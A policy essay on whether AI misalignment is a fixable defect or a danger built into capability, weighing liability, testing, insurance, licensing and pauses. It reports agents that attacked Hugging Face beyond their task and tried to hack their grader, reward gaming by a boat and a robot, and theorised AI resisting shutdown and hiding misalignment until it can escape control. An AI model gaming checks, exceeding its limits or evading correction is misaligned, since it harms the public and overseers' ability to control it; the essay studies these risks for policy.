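# Is AI misalignment a fixable defect or a danger of capability itself? The costs of each mistake and how rules should tighten as evidence grows

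## Two diagnoses of AI misalignment and two ways to be wrong

AI misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that goes against the intent of the people who built it or who use it. The standard example comes from a boat-racing game. Programmers rewarded an agent for scoring points, assuming that this would also lead it to complete the course. Instead of heading for the finish line, the agent circled indefinitely in an area where it could hit the same targets repeatedly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cite the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish misalignment from misuse, which requires a user with bad intentions, and from accidents, in which the system fails to work as designed. The boat had no malicious user and did exactly what it was rewarded for, but the reward did not match what the programmers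 wanted.

A circling boat harms nobody, but the policy debate is about far more capable systems, and the central question is what kind of problem misalignment is. One diagnosis is that it is a fixable defect, which engineers can remove from an AI system while keeping the system's capability. The other is that it is an intrinsic danger, because above some level of capability AI is dangerous however carefully developers build it with current methods. A government that believes in a fixable defect will use the tools it already applies to cars and medicines. A government that believes in an intrinsic danger will want a say in whether such systems exist at all.

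### Harm that comes off and harm that does not

A paint factory that dumps waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and the people downstream bear that cost instead. Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. The usual remedy is to make the factory pay for the damage or install a treatment plant, so that the river clears while the factory keeps making paint.

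Narayanan and Kapoor place AI safety in this tradition. Steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early aviation firms all cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences, and the race to the bottom ended once regulation made the companies bear them. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix some misalignment, since a system that does what they intend is a better product. But that reason disappears before they have fixed enough. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which partial progress on alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society, because the developer bears only part of any loss.

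A nuclear weapon is meant to be dangerous, so nobody can remove the danger and still have a weapon. Governments therefore control who may hold the materials for making one. A nuclear power station uses the same physics, but engineers can reduce the risk of an accident and still generate electricity.

Under both diagnoses, AI development creates an externality, because most of the potential loss falls on people other than the developer. The diagnoses differ on whether a safe version is within reach. If one is, a charge for the harm can get the developer to build it. If none is, the charge can only persuade the developer not to build, and only if the developer believes in the danger and could pay.

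### One thesis, two readings

Both camps can appeal to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle a system of almost any ability could have almost any goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly skilled planner could work on curing a disease or on counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed some weak constraints (a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal), but he denied that a system must become benevolent as it becomes more intelligent.

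On a hopeful reading of the thesis, if a system's goals are separate from its abilities, engineers can fix the goals and keep the abilities. If they reward the boat for finishing, it should steer as well as before.

The darker reading is that high capability is dangerous under almost any goal that developers know how to instil. This reading needs two further premises. Bostrom supplied the first, instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. A system can do more for its goal if it keeps running, and it will go on serving that goal if nobody changes it. A capable planner therefore has reason to resist shutdown and correction under nearly any final goal. The second premise is that developers cannot reliably give a system one of the rare goals that would not lead it to resist. Bostrom came close to this in a footnote, where he warned that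 although a superintelligence could logically have a human-respecting goal, giving it one would not necessarily be easy in practice.

The thesis alone, then, does not show which diagnosis is right. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the modest claim that any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible to the much stronger claim that alignment is extremely unlikely. The criticism is fair, and the stronger claim needs evidence about how training works. A more recent challenge, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), denies that beliefs and values can be cleanly separated and argues that some of what people call values shifts as cognition improves. This ought to worry those who think misalignment is fixable as well, because a goal that engineers had repaired at one level of capability might not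 stay repaired at the next.

### Who holds which view

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that misalignment is a fixable defect, based on how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. A system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before it gets major ones, so over-literal machines fail early, while they can do little damage. They call deception, where a system behaves well under test and badly later, "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect lies.

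They do not expect engineers to perfect the model's goals. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising and rely mostly on safeguards around the system: monitoring, automatic cut-offs, limits on what it may access, and humans who keep control of consequential decisions. "Fixable" here means fixable by the model and its safeguards together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, singles out this point in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and disputes that control without alignment is enough.

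In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents that struck targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, says similar but milder incidents have happened there too. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and a defender of Narayanan and Kapoor can call it the kind of early test failure that leads to redesign. But their argument also requires test failures to stay inside the test, and this one reached an outside platform.

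The case for intrinsic danger comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in new conditions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates the worry with human appetite. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced a taste for sweetness, which people can now satisfy with sucralose, which contains no energy. Training for human approval might likewise leave a system pursuing some proxy for approval, which would be harmless until the system had enough power to pursue it directly. The system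 could then do harm without malice, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, even though most of them wish orangutans well.

MIRI's *The Problem* adds the argument that the danger is intrinsic to capability. Long, difficult tasks require persistence and skill at overcoming obstacles, and a human who tries to correct the system is one more obstacle. On this account, the same machinery makes a superintelligence both effective and dangerous, so developers have no separate dangerous part to remove. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

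Even the book's thesis covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but not in the near term. The evolutionary analogy is the weakest part of the case. Developers train language models on an enormous body of human writing, which natural selection had no equivalent of, so human-like concepts are at least available for a model's goals to form around, though it is an open question whether they do form that way.

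Amodei (2026) stands between the two camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices make the risks very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, believes that safe AI is possible, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

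Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he cannot find a reason to think the same will hold for much stronger ones, or any account of how Amodei would discover that it no longer held. Amodei gives part of an answer in his earlier essay, where he contends that researchers learn a great deal about alignment from current models and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason for hope, but it does not specify what observation would make him stop, which a regulator relying on the promise would need to know.

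### A capability level and a date

These disagreements narrow once each party says which systems it means. Mowshowitz and Amodei roughly agree about current systems. MIRI is arguing about superintelligence and holds that many of the relevant problems do not naturally appear in weaker systems. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and studying their alignment was like doing human psychology on bacteria, but he favours it now. He says a more capable swarm with the same misalignment seen in the Hugging Face attack could have done catastrophic damage, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares current AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but allows that the strongest systems may soon look more like weaponizable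 nuclear material.

Whether misalignment is fixable depends on how capable the system is and on the methods developers have at the time. This can be pictured as a line marking the highest level of capability at which known methods keep misalignment within tolerable bounds. Below the line misalignment is a fixable defect, and above it an intrinsic danger. Alignment research moves the line up while developers push their systems towards it. Amodei proposes slowing capability gains without halting them, to try to keep the line ahead of the systems. MIRI believes that superintelligence lies far above the line and that no research programme will close the gap in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to this picture, because they think the danger depends much less on how capable a system is than on how much power people give it.

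They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. But if MIRI is right that the worst problems stay hidden in weaker systems, studying those systems may reveal little about the dangers of more capable ones.

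### The two errors

A regulator has to act before knowing which diagnosis is right. If we treat the choice as binary, for one level of capability at one date, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Misalignment is a fixable defect | Misalignment is an intrinsic danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators treat it as a fixable defect** | Correct: developers repair their systems and the public keeps the benefits | Missed danger |
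| **Regulators treat it as an intrinsic danger** | False alarm | Correct: restraint keeps the dangerous systems from being built, if it holds |

A missed danger means regulating an intrinsic danger as if it were a fixable defect, and at worst this error could be irreversible. A false alarm is the reverse mistake, and it leads to lost benefits and more concentrated control over AI.

A compromise between the two diagnoses does not reliably avoid both mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the ordinary risks by concentrating the market, while spreading open models has the opposite effects. Some measures, such as transparency about what developers are building, are useful under either diagnosis.

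The rules in dispute fall into five kinds. Liability requires developers to pay for harm their systems have caused. Standards set requirements in advance for how developers build, test and secure their systems. Licensing requires official approval before anyone may develop or release an AI system. A capability limit caps how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve. A pause temporarily halts the development of more capable AI systems.

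People's preferences among these mostly follow their diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor favour rules for particular sectors and oppose licences to build powerful AI. Amodei wants mandatory testing, with a government power to block release, and his November essay adds speed limits on AI that improves itself. MIRI wants governments to halt development. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for stronger justification when a rule acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They have misuse in mind, where a malicious user, rather than the developer, directly causes the harm. Misalignment involves no such user, so their objection to burdening the wrong party is much weaker there, though their objection to restricting people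 before any harm has occurred still applies.

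## What it costs to treat a dangerous capability as a fixable defect

A government that mistakes an intrinsic danger for a fixable defect will regulate AI developers much as it regulates carmakers, by making them pay for the harm they cause and requiring tests of each new system. Both rules work fairly well for cars. A faulty brake injures some people, the victims sue, the manufacturer recalls the model, and engineers add a test for that fault. This process works only if the victims, the court and the manufacturer survive the accident.

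### A debt larger than the debtor

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But after a catastrophe the firm could pay victims no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion. The firm therefore expects to gain from any release that earns it more than $10 billion, even though society gains only if the benefits exceed $1 trillion.

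Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders. Limited liability builds this problem into company law, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. The cap on losses also skews a firm's safety spending towards preventing a catastrophe rather than limiting its damage. If a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, halving that chance is worth $500 billion to society but $5 billion to the firm. Halving the damage instead is also worth $500 billion to society but nothing to the firm, because it would go bankrupt in either case.

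In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so damages would be about $10 trillion, ten times what the firm in the example is worth. In worse cases, there would be nobody to sue or no working court. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Even the $10 billion is therefore optimistic. It also assumes that the firm's managers believe the 1 per cent estimate, since managers who put the risk at zero expect to pay nothing.

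The United States has deliberately accepted a gap of this kind before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's accident liability at the most insurance it could buy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap helps victims get their money quickly but does nothing to limit the damage a reactor can do. Weil thinks the act is a poor model for AI because a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring risky conduct, and because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but don't know how to do the same for AI.

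### Adding tests to liability

If firms cannot pay for a catastrophe, testing might catch dangerous systems first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares the options in an economic model. A single developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty brings users more benefit but makes the harm to everyone else more uncertain. The developer collects the product's full value through its price but suffers the harm only as one member of the public.

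The developer wants to release whenever the benefit to a user, *u*, is greater than the expected harm to each household, σ². A planner who counts everybody's harm would release only if *u* is greater than (*N* + 1)σ², where *N* is the number of households. In a country of a million households, the developer will accept about a million times as much expected harm as it should.

Full liability solves this problem. A developer that must pay for the harm to all *N* households makes the same calculation as the planner, so it chooses the right level of novelty, the right tests and the right time to withdraw. But if its payment is capped at its revenue, it ignores any harm above the cap, so it builds something too novel and skips tests that society would want.

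Official approval alone is also not enough, because a regulator can block a harmful algorithm but the developer still decides what to build and bears only a small share of the harm from any algorithm that is approved. The developer therefore aims for more novelty than is good for society.

In 2023 Guerreiro and colleagues recommended that regulators make developers test for outside harm on a small group of users and also hold them liable for it. The test reveals the harm before full release, and a developer that sees damages would take all its revenue has no reason to keep selling. The only loss is the delay to algorithms that were already safe to release, which is small if the test is short.

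This result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the small test reveals the harm perfectly. In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that some uncertainty remains after the test. The liability cap then distorts the final release as well, because the developer can gamble on whatever the test missed.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) give different advice under the same title. They now assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Even unlimited liability then fails, because damages that a developer does not expect to pay will not deter it. The regulator should choose between immediate release and a test of a fixed size, then approve or withdraw the algorithm based on the results. In this model, that policy achieves the best possible outcome whether or not liability is limited. Approval works better than in the 2023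 model partly because the developer has already designed its algorithm and can no longer choose one that is too novel. The May 2026 preprint keeps the two-stage policy.

The economists cite the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. A bad loan product tried on 500 people hurts at most those people and perhaps their creditors. In the economists' model, too, harm grows with the number of users and stops if the regulator reverses a release. Neither assumption holds for an AI system that can copy itself out of a test or resist shutdown. Kierans and colleagues add that the danger can arise during development, and that companies may use their strongest systems internally for long periods without any regulator seeing them.

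The 2023 paper also models a product that nobody can test in advance or take back. In that case, a cap on novelty is enough to reach the best outcome, provided the regulator sets it at the right level. Novelty is not quite the same as capability, but the rule is close to a capability limit. The paper therefore supports tests plus liability when the risk resembles a fixable defect, and a cap when it resembles an intrinsic danger. The model assumes the regulator knows where to set the cap, which would be the hard part in practice.

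### What a passed test permits

Standards depend on tests, and a test can mislead in more than one way. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Someone who looks from another angle can catch that mistake. A mistake is harder to catch when a safety method reduces the risk from today's systems to a low level but stops working on stronger ones. The test result is correct for the system that passed, but people wrongly assume it applies to the next system.

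Commercial incentives encourage developers to treat one system's clean record as evidence that the next is safe. When a system passes its tests, the developer releases it and uses the revenue to build a larger one, which goes through much the same tests. Suppose each generation carries an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance over ten generations is almost 10 per cent, yet developers who reached the tenth could point to nine successes in a row. If the risk rises from 1 per cent as capability grows, the total is higher, but developers who reached the tenth generation would have the same clean record.

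Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public in early 2023. Microsoft could probably have used existing training methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, but Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because it did not, since the episode did little harm and alerted many people to the problem. No regulator could sensibly ask a company to ship a worse product as a public warning, but a standard that rewards good behaviour under test will tend to remove this kind of symptom first, whether or not it also removes the cause.

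Passing the tests also weakens liability, the other half of the regime. Under US negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil expects that a developer who had done all the customary training, adversarial testing and evaluation would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, because American courts can find that a whole industry's custom is unreasonable. In 1932, a tugboat's owners lost a case because they had sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. This precedent helps victims who can identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If the danger is intrinsic, the only effective precaution was not to build the system. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI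 Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts do not usually consider whether an activity should have been undertaken at all. For example, they consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making.

Complying with safety procedures can create false security, as it did in Japan's nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the period before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when operators followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. Weil (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that approval systems give a company little reason to keep improving safety once it has its permit.

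### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. He would first apply strict liability, which makes people who blast rock or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Then, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

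His example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer evidently released a system whose goals it did not understand, and it could not have been sure that the system would fail in such a limited way. The jury would estimate how much uninsurable risk the developer should have foreseen at the time of release and make the developer pay for it.

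Weil imagines a release that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million a life, the jury would add roughly $81 billion to the ordinary damages. This assumes that a near miss was certain to happen. If only half of such releases led to a lawsuit, the added amount would have to double.

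The proposal's strengths are that the firm pays while it still can and that the government does not need to know how to make AI safe, because the developer has to work that out. Weil also thinks juries need not be accurate, as long as they do not err consistently in one direction. The law is a bigger obstacle, because American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement unless legislators act. Other scholars see lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives, but Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

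He would also require developers to carry insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release it only after finding an insurer to cover that amount. Release would then depend partly on an insurer, who would be more cautious than a developer who dismisses the danger. He was still advocating the whole package at a talk listed in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

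In the interview with Filan, Weil says current insurance policies top out at about $10 billion, enough to cover around 1,000 deaths, and imagines a developer proving that it can buy $100 billion of coverage. Insurance would handle harms up to a limit like these, and punitive damages would charge for the risk of anything larger, though neither figure is a fixed requirement.

The two tools together still need enough near misses. Weil gives the rule of thumb that 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe allow punitive damages to cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, whereas 10 would be too few. For the $100 trillion catastrophe the arithmetic looks like this:

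| Most that a court can collect per near miss | Near misses needed for each catastrophe | Near misses needed from one system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10,000 | 100 |
| $100 billion | 1,000 | 10 |
| $1 trillion (the whole firm) | 100 | 1 |

Whichever row applies, the charge matches the risk only if the firm's expected payment is $1 trillion, which is everything it has. For a firm this large, insurance adds little money. A $100 billion policy raises what victims could collect after a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, and the expected payment from $10 billion to $11 billion. Insurance would matter more for a small developer with few assets. The insurer's incentive to be careful is also limited, because it loses the same $100 billion whether the harm is $100 billion or $100 trillion.

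### An AI that gives no near miss

The system might behave faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control, a possibility Weil himself raises. Nobody would be hurt before then, so nobody would sue, and there would be no punitive damages under any formula. After years without a claim, the insurer might well lower its premiums. If the catastrophe then came, plaintiffs could collect only what the firm and its insurer have. The deterrent would be back to $10 billion or $11 billion, against an expected harm of $1 trillion.

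Weil concedes the point. He says that if near misses are unlikely, other tools are needed, and suggests the kind of approval the US Food and Drug Administration gives drugs. But he also argues that developers respond to what they expect, so a developer who cannot tell whether its system would reveal its misalignment early still has a reason to be careful. He adds that a misaligned system might act too soon because it risks losing its goals in retraining, and that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might.

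The Hugging Face attack supports Weil's view because it was a visible failure that hurt nobody. It is much weaker evidence about systems that can wait before misbehaving. Liability also gives developers a strong reason to eliminate the failures that lead to lawsuits, and Weil worries that they might do so without reducing the catastrophic risk at all. In that case, the rule would remove the failures that serve as warnings.

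Drug-style approval might not fix the scheme, because a regulator who approves systems on their test results would see the same good behaviour that the insurer saw. To stop the silent system, the regulator would have to refuse approval until the developer could show positively that it was safe, or cap capability directly. Weil comes close to saying this. He told Filan that no policy short of an outright ban on systems beyond a certain level will solve the case of a system that looked safe on everything anyone could have known. He doubts that governments could enforce such a ban worldwide.

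### Losses that stay lost

Only some of the harms from a missed danger are permanent, so how late a government can safely discover its mistake depends on the kind of harm. Loss of human control is the clearest permanent harm, because recalls, damages, new laws and any other later correction all depend on people still being able to switch the system off or change it.

Model weights are permanent in the narrower sense that nobody can recall them once a developer publishes them or a thief copies them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The harm depends on what the model can do and how well others can defend against it. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend that developers guard the weights of risky systems and offer access through their own servers, where they can still restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be worse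 than they thought.

Investors can still write off a data centre, and a hospital that relies on an AI system can still go back to older procedures. Both would be expensive and disruptive, and the expense makes governments less willing to act.

In the 2024 version of the Guerreiro model, even an honest regulator would hesitate to refuse an algorithm that was not worth developing once it has been built. This weakens a threat to refuse all but the right algorithm, which could in theory get developers to build it. Suppose an algorithm costs $50 billion to develop and would bring $60 billion in benefits and $30 billion in expected harm. Before development, the project has a net loss of $20 billion. Once the $50 billion is spent, releasing the algorithm yields a net gain of $30 billion, so the regulator approves it. Developers who foresee this have little reason to hold back.

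Dependence also makes a system harder to withdraw, as more businesses reorganise around it. Politics can add to the difficulty. Weil recalls that in 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. A missed danger may therefore go on for years with no visible cost except investment, while limits become harder to impose. If the government finds its mistake in that period, it can still pay to reverse course.

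### What probability estimates can settle

Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. MIRI puts it above 90 per cent, near the top of the range. Filan says that many people put the danger from AI development in general above 10 per cent. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the threat, with two other Turing Award winners, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think the fears are overblown.

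All of these estimates are judgments, because there are no past superintelligences from which to count disasters. They show that well-informed people disagree widely and that many of them do not think the danger is negligible, but not that any particular figure is right. They are also often answers to different questions. MIRI's figure, for example, is conditional on how governments behave.

They also don't give the risk of a particular release, which a jury or an insurer needs. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole could mean about 0.1 per cent for each of a hundred systems, or that 99 are harmless and one carries the full 10 per cent.

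Liability fails however likely a catastrophe is. In the example, the firm can pay only $1 trillion of a $100 trillion loss, so it bears 1 per cent of the expected harm whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million. The probability does matter when choosing between rules, because a stricter rule has the lower expected cost only when the probability is above a certain point, called the action threshold. That threshold depends partly on what the stricter rule would cost if the danger turned out not to exist.

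## What it costs to treat a fixable defect as a dangerous capability

When a government halts AI development over a defect that engineers could have fixed, the public needlessly loses the benefits. This loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt system would have cured, whereas the victims of an accident can be named. The loss is therefore easy for governments to ignore and for enthusiasts to exaggerate.

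### Bostrom's case against waiting

The largest estimate of the loss comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to raise the alarm about AI. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

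He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33 per cent.

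A government can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. But someone with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research removes more risk than a year of delay adds. In Bostrom's model the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. These are some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

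| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is making slow but real progress. Rearranging the formula shows that if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the planner launches once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. A planner who starts at 50 per cent would therefore wait nine years and still accept an almost one-in-five chance of human extinction.

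The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching now. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay goes back to zero. It rises to 4.4 years if people value extra years less the more of them they have.

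We can use the same model to estimate the harm of a false alarm by setting the risk of catastrophe to zero. The average living person then loses about 34 years of life expectancy from a one-year delay, because they have a 2.5 per cent chance of missing out on 1,400 years. If AI would have added only 20 years, they lose about six months. Almost all of the estimated loss therefore depends on a forecast about medicine that nobody can check yet.

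In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's moral assumptions. He points out that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the enormous number who might live later. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept any serious risk of everyone's death for a chance at a thousand-year life, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take that risk.

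Bostrom mostly concedes the first point. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he does not endorse this stance all things considered and sees it as one part of a more complex moral view. He added that governments in practice care more about living citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk figure could equally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the formula would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to risks this large. The calculation is still a useful reminder that waiting means more deaths if the benefits are real, and that anyone who favours waiting needs a reason to expect the risk to fall.

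### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

If a cure arrives ten years late, people who die in the meantime never get it, but everyone born afterwards still does. So how much a delay matters depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that when he counted future generations in a 2003 paper, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

A permanent ban would deprive everyone of the benefits, and a temporary halt can become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always decides to go in a little later. The delay could continue even if no individual keeps putting things off. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting another few decades always suits them, and by then a new group with the same interests has replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent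 such a delay, but he worries about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

If development of stronger models halts, programmers and doctors also keep the models they already use, and businesses go on finding new uses for them. The loss is what stronger models would have added, which starts small and grows as the halt continues. If existing models help researchers slow ageing, the loss will be smaller, because more people will live to see the halt end. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays.

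By contrast, withdrawing a model that people already use immediately harms those who have organised their work around it.

### Drugs, reactors and implants

Other industries offer evidence about the drawbacks of strict rules. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. The FDA could already block drugs that were not shown to be safe, but it had to act within 180 days. The new law also removed that deadline. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

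Sam Peltzman used prescription sales and spending on doctors up to 1962 to model how many new drugs would have appeared after that year without the law. The model projected about 41 a year. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

The weak point of Peltzman's estimate is its projection that drug introductions, which had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, would have recovered without the law. If they had stayed at 27, the law would account for a loss of 11 drugs a year instead of 25. The FDA argued that companies were running out of things to discover, but a comparison with Britain supports Peltzman. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.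 Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that drugs rated ineffective by the American Medical Association made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it, so the law does not seem to have screened out the ineffective ones.

The study is good evidence that an approval rule can suppress a large share of new products. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI systems should need safety approval, because Peltzman measured the effect of requiring proof that a drug was useful and left safety for separate work. The FDA had already kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market under the older safety rule. A licence aimed at misalignment would resemble that rule more than the 1962 law.

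Japan's response to the Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows how switching off something people rely on can cause harm. The country shut down its nuclear reactors and burned fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices, so households used less heating and more people died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate about 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. They compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident and a projected 130 from radiation. If the effect was similar across the rest of the country, higher prices killed more people within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

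A regulator needs to weigh the deaths caused by the shutdown against the future accidents it prevented, and nobody knows how many it prevented. The study instead compares the shutdown deaths with those from an accident that had already happened, most of which came from the evacuation, itself a precaution. For AI, the study is relevant to withdrawing systems already in use. Halting new development would be more like deciding not to build the next reactor, which wouldn't make anyone's heating more expensive than it already was.

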